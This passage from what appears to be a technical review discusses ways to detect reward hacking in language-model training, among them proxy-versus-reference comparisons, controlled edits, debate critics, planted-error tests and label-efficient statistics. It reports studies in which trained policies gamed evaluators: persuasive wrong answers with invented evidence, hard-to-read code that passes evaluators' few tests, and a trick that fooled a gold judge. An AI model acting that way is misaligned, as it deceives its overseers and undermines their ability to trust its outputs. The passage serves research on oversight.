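The last row covers at most 43 examples, so it is only a rough guide. The same four models were also 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on the two datasets of long tool-use transcripts than on the others. Quan and colleagues can't say whether length is the reason, because those datasets differ in several other ways.

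A model with high accuracy on a balanced benchmark can still raise many false alarms in a real run. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean responses, the lowest rate of the six models. If half the examples were hacks, its overall accuracy of 93.4% implies that it caught about 89% of them. If 200 of 10,000 responses from a checkpoint were hacks, it would catch about 178 of them and wrongly flag about 216 clean responses, so fewer than half of its flags would be right. For GPT-5 Nano, which wrongly flagged 35.3% of clean responses, only about one flag in twenty would be right. The newest and strongest models may do better than any of these six, but flags will always be less reliable when hacks are rare than on a balanced test.

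A more basic reason these results may not carry over to a learned reward model is that the judge may not know the model's flaws. In School of Reward Hacks, the largest of the six datasets, the task describes the flawed measure, so a judge can see what the response is exploiting. A response that exploits a reward model's unknown bias towards confident openings may just look confident. Direct labelling is therefore most useful for hacks that are visible in a single transcript, while comparing scores is more useful for habits that only show up across many transcripts.

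### Removing the suspected feature

The two approaches work best together. Wang and colleagues date the start of hacking to the first step at which two measures both pass a threshold: the average gap between proxy and reference, and the share of high-scoring responses that contain the planted feature. Across the twelve pairs of thresholds they tried, the start varied by fewer than 50 steps in five of the six runs where hacking occurred, and by 142 in the sixth, where the policy had to learn a difficult format.

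In an ordinary run, nobody knows in advance which feature explains the gaps. The tester has to read the responses with the largest gaps, look for something they share, and check that it is less common in the checkpoint's other responses. A heading that appears in 60% of the overrated responses and 58% of the rest doesn't explain the gaps. Language models can help with the search. *RewardExplainer* (2026) had one propose explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, tested the explanations with controlled edits, and obtained six suspected exploits.

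A controlled edit changes the suspected feature and as little else as possible. In a simple case, OpenAI's researchers added "What should I do?" to summaries. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives instructions for subtler edits. One makes a response vaguer by touching briefly on many topics, and another makes it more concrete while keeping it about the same length. If the length changed, the scorers might be reacting to that instead. Rewriting alone might also affect the scores, so the tester should have the editing model rephrase some responses without removing the feature to measure that effect.

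The tester then scores the original and edited versions with both the reward model and the reference:

| Effect of removing the feature | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Proxy score falls, reference score stays the same or rises | The policy was exploiting the feature, or the two evaluators have different standards |
| Both scores fall | The feature improved the response, or both evaluators overrate it |
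| Proxy score stays the same, reference score rises | The reference dislikes the feature |
| Neither score changes | The feature did not cause the gap |

Reward hacking is the best explanation for a gap when the reference score has fallen during training, the overrated responses share a feature that has become more common, and removing that feature lowers the proxy score without making the responses worse. If the reference score has only levelled off, the other two findings can still show hacking, since the policy may be raising its proxy score without improving its responses.

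The edit can't show whether a gap comes from reward hacking or from a difference in standards. If the reward model scores a brief refusal higher and the reference scores a careful answer higher, replacing the refusal with the answer will lower the reward-model score and raise the reference score, just as removing a hack would. The developer has to decide how the model being trained should handle such questions before anyone can say which score was wrong.

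## Can the same responses fool the reference too?

Comparing reward-model scores with reference judgements exposes reward hacking only if the reference rejects some of what the reward model wrongly accepts. If both overrate the same responses, both scores rise as the policy learns to produce more of them, and the tester concludes that training is going well. Controlled edits don't solve this, because removing a feature that both overrate lowers both scores, just as removing a useful feature would.

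Reward models can make correlated errors, and human labellers can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that labellers sometimes choose an option that only appears to match what they want. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If the same people had judged the result again, they would have made the same mistake.

Later experiments tested whether training against one scorer also makes a policy better at fooling an evaluator that played no part in the training.

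### People with a few minutes to check an answer

The best-known test with people is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), by Jiaxin Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024). A different Wen led the tests of reward-model accuracy described earlier. The 2024 study used two tasks with answer keys, so that the researchers could tell when an evaluator had approved a wrong answer. In QuALITY, a set of reading questions, the policy picked one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In APPS, a set of programming problems, it wrote a program that had to pass every test (34 on average).

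The rewards used in training imitated human judgement. For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One was task-specific and trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The other was general and trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the researchers watched evaluators work and found that the evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

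The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through a freelance marketplace and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each reading answer and ten for each program, which they could run on their own tests. For each task, they judged answers that the policies from before and after training gave to 250 questions, without knowing which policy wrote which answer. They earned more for correct verdicts.

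| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely rose, so a tester who relied on the evaluators' approval would have reported an improvement that mostly hadn't happened. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than random guessing.

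The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so it shows how convincing the wrong answers were. The sampling plan provided about 100 such questions per comparison. The increases of 24.1 and 18.3 points in the first and last rows therefore have standard errors of roughly seven points each, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the results. Evaluators weren't trying less hard either. Readers used their full three minutes on responses from both before and after the policy's training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540 before training).

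After training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote. The evaluators' verdicts were not part of the reward, but they had the same weakness because both relied on a few simple tests.

### Bugs in the training setup

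Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that the reading policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The code cut the stories to fit a limit of 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged the remaining text insufficient to settle about 86–88% of the questions. The reward model was given the question, both possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but couldn't check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues retrained the policy with the original code, it answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

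They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, this time giving both the policy and the reward model the whole story. They also used a newer language model and had it explain its reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. It had fallen when they reran the original setup. The missing text therefore explains why the policy didn't learn to answer well, but the decline must also have depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

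The faults in the programming task were milder. The code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming policy or the one with the task-specific reward model, or repeat the human evaluation.

They agree that, in theory, optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback. But they object to presenting this experiment as evidence of what standard training does, since developers would normally treat such faults as serious bugs.

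Wen's team replied that the limits were a realistic part of the design. They argued that a reward model without the article is in a similar position to a person who has only a few minutes to check a long one, and that earlier research had also used judges who couldn't see the full text. They added that truncation is common in popular training software, although the largest companies may have enough computing power to avoid it. They stand by their conclusion but accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception.

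The critics seem to be right that the setup was unrealistic. A reward model that never sees the story cannot check a sentence the policy quotes from it, but even a hurried reader can. The original paper's control experiment also suggests that the reward made a large difference. When Wen and colleagues trained policies directly on correctness, more answers were correct and the evaluators' false positive rate rose much less. The published figures are therefore a poor guide to how much a well-run training process would mislead people.

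The human measurements are still valid despite the criticism, because the bugs affected what the policy learned but didn't change the passages the evaluators could read, the time they had or the answer key. Wrong answers from the trained policies did convince more people, including people who had no part in the training. A policy that learns to get high scores from a reward model that can't check its claims can therefore also convince people who could check them but don't have time. Reward models often score claims about documents or events that they can't look up.

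*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides similar evidence. Training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. All four kinds of misleading language that the researchers tracked also became more common, including unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### When a stronger AI judge is fooled too

An AI judge has time to read the whole passage, but it has its own weaknesses. Liu and colleagues studied them in an experiment modelled on the one by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. Their gold judge was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which graded responses from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 graded examples to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave a grade immediately, while others reasoned first and had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its grades. They then trained policies of 4 to 8 billion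 parameters against the smaller judges for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge graded the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

The comparison worked for the judges that graded immediately. The training judges' grades climbed towards 9, while the gold judge's eventually fell. Larger training judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

For the 4- and 8-billion-parameter judges that had learned the gold judge's reasoning, both sets of grades rose together. The gold judge's grades rose slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then much faster. From the curves alone, these looked like the best runs of the experiment. The researchers then read 100 responses from one of the policies and found that it consistently used a trick that earned high grades without doing what the user had asked.

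The trick also worked on a judge not used in the experiment. In the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The policy, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below OpenAI's much larger o3 (92.4%). GPT-4.1 used different prompts from the gold judge and compared responses instead of grading them. But both judges come from the same developer, so they may share more weaknesses than judges from different developers would.

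The trick was less effective on the benchmark's harder general prompts, where the policy scored 39.1%. Policies that started from two other language models also scored lower on the benchmark. But another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

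An ordinary test of the training judges would not have predicted which runs would fool the gold judge. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses, with 100 meaning perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Did the gold judge's grades expose the hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, grades at once | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, grades at once with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Yes |
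| 8B, reasons first but never saw the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Yes |
| 4B, learned the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, learned the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | No |

Both 8-billion-parameter judges reasoned before grading, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. Learning the gold judge's reasoning was essential. A plausible explanation is that the smaller judges copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the gold judge. Gupta and Joshi describe the reasoning judges as having "moved the hacking to the gold judge".

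This is awkward for developers, who often train a cheap judge to imitate their best one. As the imitation improves, the best judge becomes a less independent reference.

Choosing a reference from another model family helps only somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured how often 21 configurations of AI judges made the same errors when checking product data. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. By the formula for effective votes used earlier, two judges from one family count as about 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families count as about 1.5.

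In Kohli's study of nine judges, all nine were wrong about the same 51 of the 1,000 items. Training against any one of these judges and using another as the reference would not have exposed those mistakes. The set of items was also fixed, so no policy was learning to produce more like them.

Combining different kinds of reference should help more than adding another AI judge. Anyone who read one of the winning Llama responses could have seen that it hadn't done the task. The persuasive wrong answers about the stories fooled human readers, but checking them against the answer key showed they were wrong.

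### Why correcting for known errors can make things worse

Testers can measure how often a reference makes mistakes and adjust its results, but this works only while the error rates stay the same. Suppose half of a policy's answers are correct both before and after training. Evaluators always approve 85% of the correct answers, but the share of wrong answers they approve rises from 41% to 65%, much as it did with the task-specific reward model. (The 85% is invented for the example.) Approval is then

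before training: 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 41% = 63%

after training: 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 65% = 75%

Approval has risen by 12 points without any improvement in the answers. The standard correction reverses the calculation. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and the false positive rate is the share of wrong ones:

estimated share correct = (observed approval − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

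| | Approval | False positive rate used | Estimated share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63% | 41% | 50% |
| After training, old rate | 75% | 41% | 77% |
| After training, new rate | 75% | 65% | 50% |

Correcting with the old error rates makes the estimate less accurate, increasing the false gain from 12 points to 27.

Remeasuring the false positive rate gives the right answer, but less precisely. The denominator has shrunk from 0.44 to 0.20, so the correction now multiplies any error in the approval rate by five. With 200 verdicts, the standard error is about 3 percentage points for the approval rate and about 15 for the corrected estimate.

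Real evaluators can do even worse. If half of the answers are correct and 58.5% of the verdicts are wrong, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate is 1 − 2 × 0.585, or −0.17. The evaluators then approve wrong answers more often than correct ones, so a higher approval rate is a sign of fewer correct answers.

Gupta and Joshi cite a similarly large change in the false positive rate of an automatic checker without an answer key, which accepted 32% of wrong answers from weak models but 83% of those from strong ones. These were different models rather than one policy in training, but a policy that improves during training could have a similar effect.

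### More time, more knowledge and a critic

More time would probably help evaluators with the reading questions, since groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key. But those people didn't face a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit or compare evaluators of different ability, so their study can't show how many of the extra errors more time or more capable evaluators would prevent.

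Reviewers can miss errors even when they have more time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors spent a median of 50 minutes per task reviewing code in which other people had inserted bugs, but they caught far fewer of the bugs than language models asked to point out faults. The best of these models was CriticGPT, which OpenAI had trained for this purpose. The contractors knew Python but sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge a task required, so better-qualified reviewers would probably have narrowed the gap.

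An AI critic can be useful to an evaluator who doesn't fully trust it. If the critic claims that a program fails on an empty list, the evaluator can run it on one. Critics also invent faults, so this check matters.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how much a critic helps a weaker AI judge on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles with known answers. In the baseline, a strong model answered a question and defended its answer to the judge. In the other condition, a critic from the same strong model also told the judge whether it agreed and why. The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, the agreement measure introduced earlier, here calculated against the correct verdicts.

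| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points |

In the first three pairings, the critic reduced the judge's false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points without making it reject noticeably more correct answers. That is the kind of error that hides reward hacking. Further rounds of argument added almost nothing, so one critique is enough. (The gain for the larger Qwen pair was only 7.3 points with simpler instructions.)

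The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often stopped checking the answer once a critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on a critic. Because they studied only five pairings, they regard the rule as a well-supported hypothesis, and they haven't tested it on open-ended work.

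The newest results with people are encouraging but modest. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. The full study had 507 participants, about half of whom started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 generated all the arguments. Participants who read a debate between two copies of the model, one defending each statement, improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. A separate group questioned a single copy that defended one statement, and their accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

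A person with a single adviser is in a similar position to a rater reading one persuasive response, so it is not surprising that the adviser didn't help. But even after a debate, people were wrong more than 40% of the time. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result in the study.

Debate was less reliable for AI judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. No way of combining AI judges significantly improved their accuracy. In panels of similar AI judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, but the reverse was true in more varied panels. A developer who uses a panel as the reference should therefore choose varied judges and record each one's verdict before any discussion.

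Critics can also help in training. Carro and colleagues describe the first evidence that debate during training reduces reward hacking, but in another experiment they cite, the debaters learned to exploit the judge. As with judges, a critic used in training should not also be part of the reference.

Developers could also divide the work between people and AI according to what each does best. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people were significantly more accurate than an AI fact-checker on the claims about which the AI was less confident, so developers could send those claims to people. People should also check a random sample of the other claims, because the AI may confidently accept errors.

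### Testing the evaluators with planted errors

A tester can measure how often evaluators miss mistakes by putting known errors into good responses and mixing these with the other responses. This works even for open-ended responses, where nobody can write an answer key. For example, an expert can change a dose in a good medical explanation and check which evaluators notice.

The planted errors have to be real and hard enough to be informative. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers put 100 errors into ten psychology papers, but the AI models reviewing the papers caught the errors so easily that the test was useless for comparing the models. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a good way to check that planted flaws are real. Human reviewers see an original experiment and an altered version side by side and choose the sounder one. They learn what the flaw was only after choosing,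 and then say whether it was fair and important.

The tester also needs unaltered copies, because an evaluator who rejects everything will catch every planted error. *EngTrace* (2025) planted 120 defects in engineering solutions and counted one as caught only if the judge flagged the altered step but not the original. Half were wrong digits, and half misstated a rule or formula without changing any number. None of the four AI judges labelled more than about a third of the misstated rules as errors.

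Even carefully planted errors can make an evaluator look better than it is. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that withholds answers to database questions when it doubts them. Checks that relied on an AI judge led it to withhold 70–90% of the answers with planted errors, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had actually produced. Measured on planted errors, its false positive rate would be 10–30%, but on real errors it was 56%.

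Wen and colleagues found an even larger difference with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. This kind of detector almost perfectly separated good programs from bad ones (an AUROC of 99.3%) on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on the policy that Wen and colleagues trained themselves.

On tasks with answer keys, the tester can avoid this problem by using the policy's own wrong answers. If the tester mixes some of these from each checkpoint, along with correct answers, into the evaluators' ordinary work, the results give up-to-date values for both rates in the correction formula.

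On open-ended tasks, experts could plant the same kinds of error in responses from early and late checkpoints while keeping each response's style. If evaluators catch 80 of 100 planted errors in the early responses but only 55 of 100 in the late ones, a difference of about four standard errors, something about the late responses is making errors harder to notice. Both detection rates may be overestimates, but the drop would still suggest that rising approval overstates the improvement.

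## What the labels cost and whether cheaper signals can replace them

Keeping an evaluator's error rates up to date takes human labels, and so does the basic comparison between checkpoints. Suppose a policy's true win rate falls from 62% to 55% between two checkpoints. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall (80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a change when there is none. With independent samples, the number of comparisons needed at each checkpoint is about

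n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two win rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is about 770. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number, so a fall of 3.5 points would take about 3,100 comparisons at each checkpoint. A fall of 14 points, as in the earlier example with 200 prompts, takes only about 190.

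That assumes every label is right. If labels match the truth 75% of the time and err equally in both directions, a true win rate p shows up as 0.25 + 0.5p, which halves the visible difference:

| Labels that match the truth | Visible win rates | Comparisons at each checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62.0% and 55.0% | 770 |
| 90% | 59.6% and 54.0% | 1,220 |
| 84% | 58.2% and 53.4% | 1,700 |
| 75% | 56.0% and 52.5% | 3,200 |

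Labellers can be as inaccurate as the last row assumes. Two people who are each right 75% of the time agree on 62.5% of pairs, slightly more than OpenAI's labellers did when comparing two summaries from their final policy. At a dollar a label, a curve with 20 such points would cost $64,000. Experts cost much more. The professionals in the GDPval study took over an hour per comparison, so even 770 comparisons at each of two checkpoints would take more than 1,500 hours.

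Testing many checkpoints also makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Dividing the 5% by 20 keeps the overall risk below 5%, but raises the number of comparisons needed with perfect labels from 770 to about 1,470.

### Reusing prompts and repeating labels

Using the same prompts at both checkpoints reduces the number of prompts needed, because some prompts are easy to win and others hard whichever checkpoint answers them. That number then depends on how often the result changes between checkpoints. Suppose the policy goes from a win to a loss on 16% of prompts and from a loss to a win on 9%. The win rate still falls by seven points, but the tester needs only about 390 prompts, since the other 75% add no noise to the difference.

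Noisy labels remove most of this saving. If each label is independently wrong a quarter of the time, many results appear to change when they haven't, and the apparent share of changed results rises from 25% to about 44%. The tester then needs about 2,800 prompts, compared with 3,200 without reuse. Reusing prompts is still worthwhile because it costs nothing, but it helps most when the labels are accurate.

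Another option is to collect several labels for each comparison and take the majority. With three independent labels that are each right 75% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. This reduces the comparisons needed to about 1,700 but raises the labels needed to 5,000. If new responses are cheap to generate, those labels are better used on new comparisons.

Repeated labels help even less when raters make the same mistakes. If every rater prefers the wrong response on the same quarter of the prompts, the majority will be wrong on that quarter, and collecting more labels will narrow the error bars without removing the bias.

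AI judges have the same problem. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that a judge's verdicts alone can't show whether its preference for long responses is a bias, because the long responses might be better. Removing the preference therefore requires an assumption from outside the data, which a few trusted labels can test. The paper also found a strong bias towards long responses in cheap judges and none in frontier ones, so a tester can't apply one judge's correction to another.

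### Combining a few human labels with many cheap ones

Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of human labels to correct a large number of AI judgements:

estimate = judge's average over all judged responses + average of (human − judge) over the labelled responses

Suppose an AI judge prefers the policy's response on 70% of 5,000 prompts. On another 200 prompts, chosen at random, the judge prefers it 71% of the time and people prefer it 55%. The human rate is 16 points lower, so the estimated human preference rate is 70 − 16 = 54%.

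This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, but it may not be much more precise than the human labels alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance for yes-or-no judgements, which is equivalent to

variance = p(1 − p)/n + (D − g²)/m

Here p is the share of responses the judge prefers, n is the number of responses that only the judge sees, m is the number that people label too, D is how often people and the judge disagree, and g is the average difference between them. Suppose that, of the 200 labelled responses, the judge alone prefers 20% and people alone prefer 4%. D is then 24%, and the results are:

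| Method | Estimated win rate | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 70% | 0.6 points | (biased) |
| 200 human labels alone | 55% | 3.5 points | 200 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 54% | 3.3 points | about 220 |
| Tuned version (PPI++) | 54.4% | 3.0 points | about 270 |

The tuned version multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight, which is usually between 0 and 1 and is 0.56 here. If the judge is inaccurate, the weight is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

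The 5,000 AI judgements therefore reduce uncertainty about as much as 70 more human labels would. Collecting more AI judgements would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels. With unlimited AI judgements, the tuned method multiplies the number of human labels needed by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the AI judge's verdicts and people's. The correlation in the example is 0.53, so the number needed would fall from 770 to about 560. Halving it would require a correlation of 0.71.

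Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no correction method can save more than half of the human labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. The savings in their experiments were smaller still. A developer testing a frontier policy may have no judge clearly better than the policy, and so should probably plan for a modest saving.

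The method can also be unreliable with very few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested it in about 3.7 million simulated trials with no real difference to find. Standard tests on uncorrected judge scores produced too many false positives, while the corrected tests kept them near the intended rate. The paper sets a minimum of 15 human labels. That may be enough for the tests to be valid, but in the example above, 15 labels would leave a standard error of about 12 points, which is too large to detect a seven-point fall.

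Researchers have started to use the method outside simulations. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to ranked lists and tests this version on a public benchmark and in a live A/B test. The adaptation is needed because people label individual documents, but the score covers a whole query's results. Tracking one policy through training is harder in one respect, because the policy may be learning to exploit the judge.

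### Measuring the correction at every checkpoint

The correction in the example, −16 points, applies only to the checkpoint that produced those responses. Suppose the judge had preferred 66% of the responses from an earlier checkpoint, where the correction was only −4 points:

| | Judge alone | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 66% | −4 points | 62% |
| Late checkpoint, early correction | 70% | −4 points | 66% |
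| Late checkpoint, new correction | 70% | −16 points | 54% |

Reusing the early correction makes an eight-point fall look like a four-point rise. Even with the new correction, 200 labels per checkpoint are too few to detect the fall reliably. If each estimate has a standard error of 3.3 points, the fall is only 1.7 times the standard error of the difference between the two estimates.

Reusing a correction is more tempting with the formula from the previous section, which uses the judge's true and false positive rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that this formula still works on a new set of responses if the judge's mistakes depend only on whether a response is actually good. In that case, a tester could measure the two rates once and apply them to every checkpoint.

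Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered biology questions with known answers. Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of its lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
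| Same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Sharing the judge's error rates between the two models made the result much worse than leaving the judge uncorrected, and the interval did not reveal the problem. The judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 0.38 on Qwen's answers but by only 0.09 on Gemma's. The formula divides by this difference, so a small mismatch in the rates can produce a large error in the result. PPI++ got the direction of the difference between the models right but overstated its size, and its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting the gap between the judge's two rates for each model and making weaker claims when it is small. Two checkpoints of one policy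 may resemble each other more than Gemma and Qwen do, but reward hacking is the kind of change that would make the judge's error rates differ between them.

The labelled responses must also be a random sample from the checkpoint. If people label only the responses that look suspicious, the correction applies only to those responses.

A tester could use the reward model itself as the cheap judge, provided its scores are on the same scale as the human labels. The correction would then be the proxy–reference gap with its sign reversed. But this would save few labels late in a hacked run, because a reward model that accepts nearly everything scores good and bad responses almost the same, so its scores contain little information about what people would say. Whichever judge supplies the cheap labels, the method estimates what the human labellers would say about all the responses, so any bias those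 labellers share stays in the estimate.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

These methods need fewer labels, but they still need some. Other researchers have looked for signs of reward hacking that require no quality labels during training. One such sign, the self-internalization gap from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, uses only the policy and the rubrics.

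At each checkpoint, the policy sees a prompt together with its rubric and writes ten responses. The tester then calculates how probable the same policy finds those responses with the rubric in view and without it:

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

If the responses' average log-probability per token is −1.10 without the rubric and −0.80 with it, the gap is −0.30. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the responses with the rubric in view. A gap closer to zero means that the policy, given only the prompt, has become more likely to write what it would have written with the rubric. With its sign flipped, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it.

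This is informative only if the responses written with the rubric are good and stay good. In the two runs with the weak training judge, the panel of three frontier models gave those responses average scores of 81% in medicine and 67% in science, and the scores hardly changed during training. Even the initial policy scored 75% and 65% when it could see the rubric. The policy's ordinary responses never came close to those scores in either run.

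In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so under the weak judge it provided no signal to stop training. Longer responses don't seem to explain the result. Responses lengthened more under the weak judge (4.1 times in medicine and 2.4 times in science) than under the strong one (2.8 and 1.6 times), yet the gap stopped closing under the weak judge.

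The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because two curves that both rise quickly and then flatten will correlate highly even if they disagree about when the decline begins. The timing of the peak is a better test, but 100 steps is about a fifth of a run. Under the strong judge, both peaks came near the end of the run, where any steadily rising measure would also peak. The useful evidence therefore comes from the runs with the weak judge, including two with larger policies. In those two, the peaks coincided exactly for the 14-billion-parameter policy and were 75 steps apart for the 32-billion-parameter one.

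The practical benefit was also small. For the three policy sizes in medicine, stopping when the gap peaked gave a panel score at most 0.13 points below the best checkpoint's. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training score gave a panel score between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the best. A good stopping signal would help more in a run that collapsed, but nobody has yet shown that the gap works in such a run.

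The larger problem is that the researchers validated the gap against an AI panel applying the same rubrics. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, even though the panel preferred the initial policy's responses when it judged without the rubric. The gap measures progress towards what the policy would write if it were shown the rubric, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric. It also can't distinguish a policy that has started hacking from one that has stopped learning, and it can't be measured for a reward model without written criteria, because there is no rubric to show the policy.

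### Changing the format to see whether the score moves

Evaluator Stress Tests look for responses whose scores depend too much on formatting. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, make five versions of a response with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, while keeping the length within 5%. They make five more by paraphrasing the content or extracting the key information while keeping the format. The judge scores them all, and the researchers calculate

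format share = F / (F + C)

F is how far the score falls, on average, when the format changes, and C is how far it falls when the content changes. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If F is 0.3 and C is 0.1, the share is 0.75, which is above the threshold of 0.6, so the test flags the response. Developers can run the test at every checkpoint without asking anyone whether the response is good.

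The formula is supposed to give a share between 0 and 1, but it gives 1.6 in the paper's example of format gaming, where F is 0.31 and C is −0.12. C can also be small for reasons unrelated to gaming, since a faithful paraphrase shouldn't lower a good response's score by much.

To test the method, three people labelled each of 1,200 cases from four tasks, including summarisation and answering questions with citations, and found gaming in 17.1% of them. The paper reports a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged cases that were gaming) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of gaming cases that were flagged). These figures are identical to those for summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge, the best of eight combinations of task and judge. Elsewhere the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system on all 1,200 cases, which fits the eight results better. At those rates, the system caught about 154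 of 205 gaming cases and wrongly flagged about 61 others.

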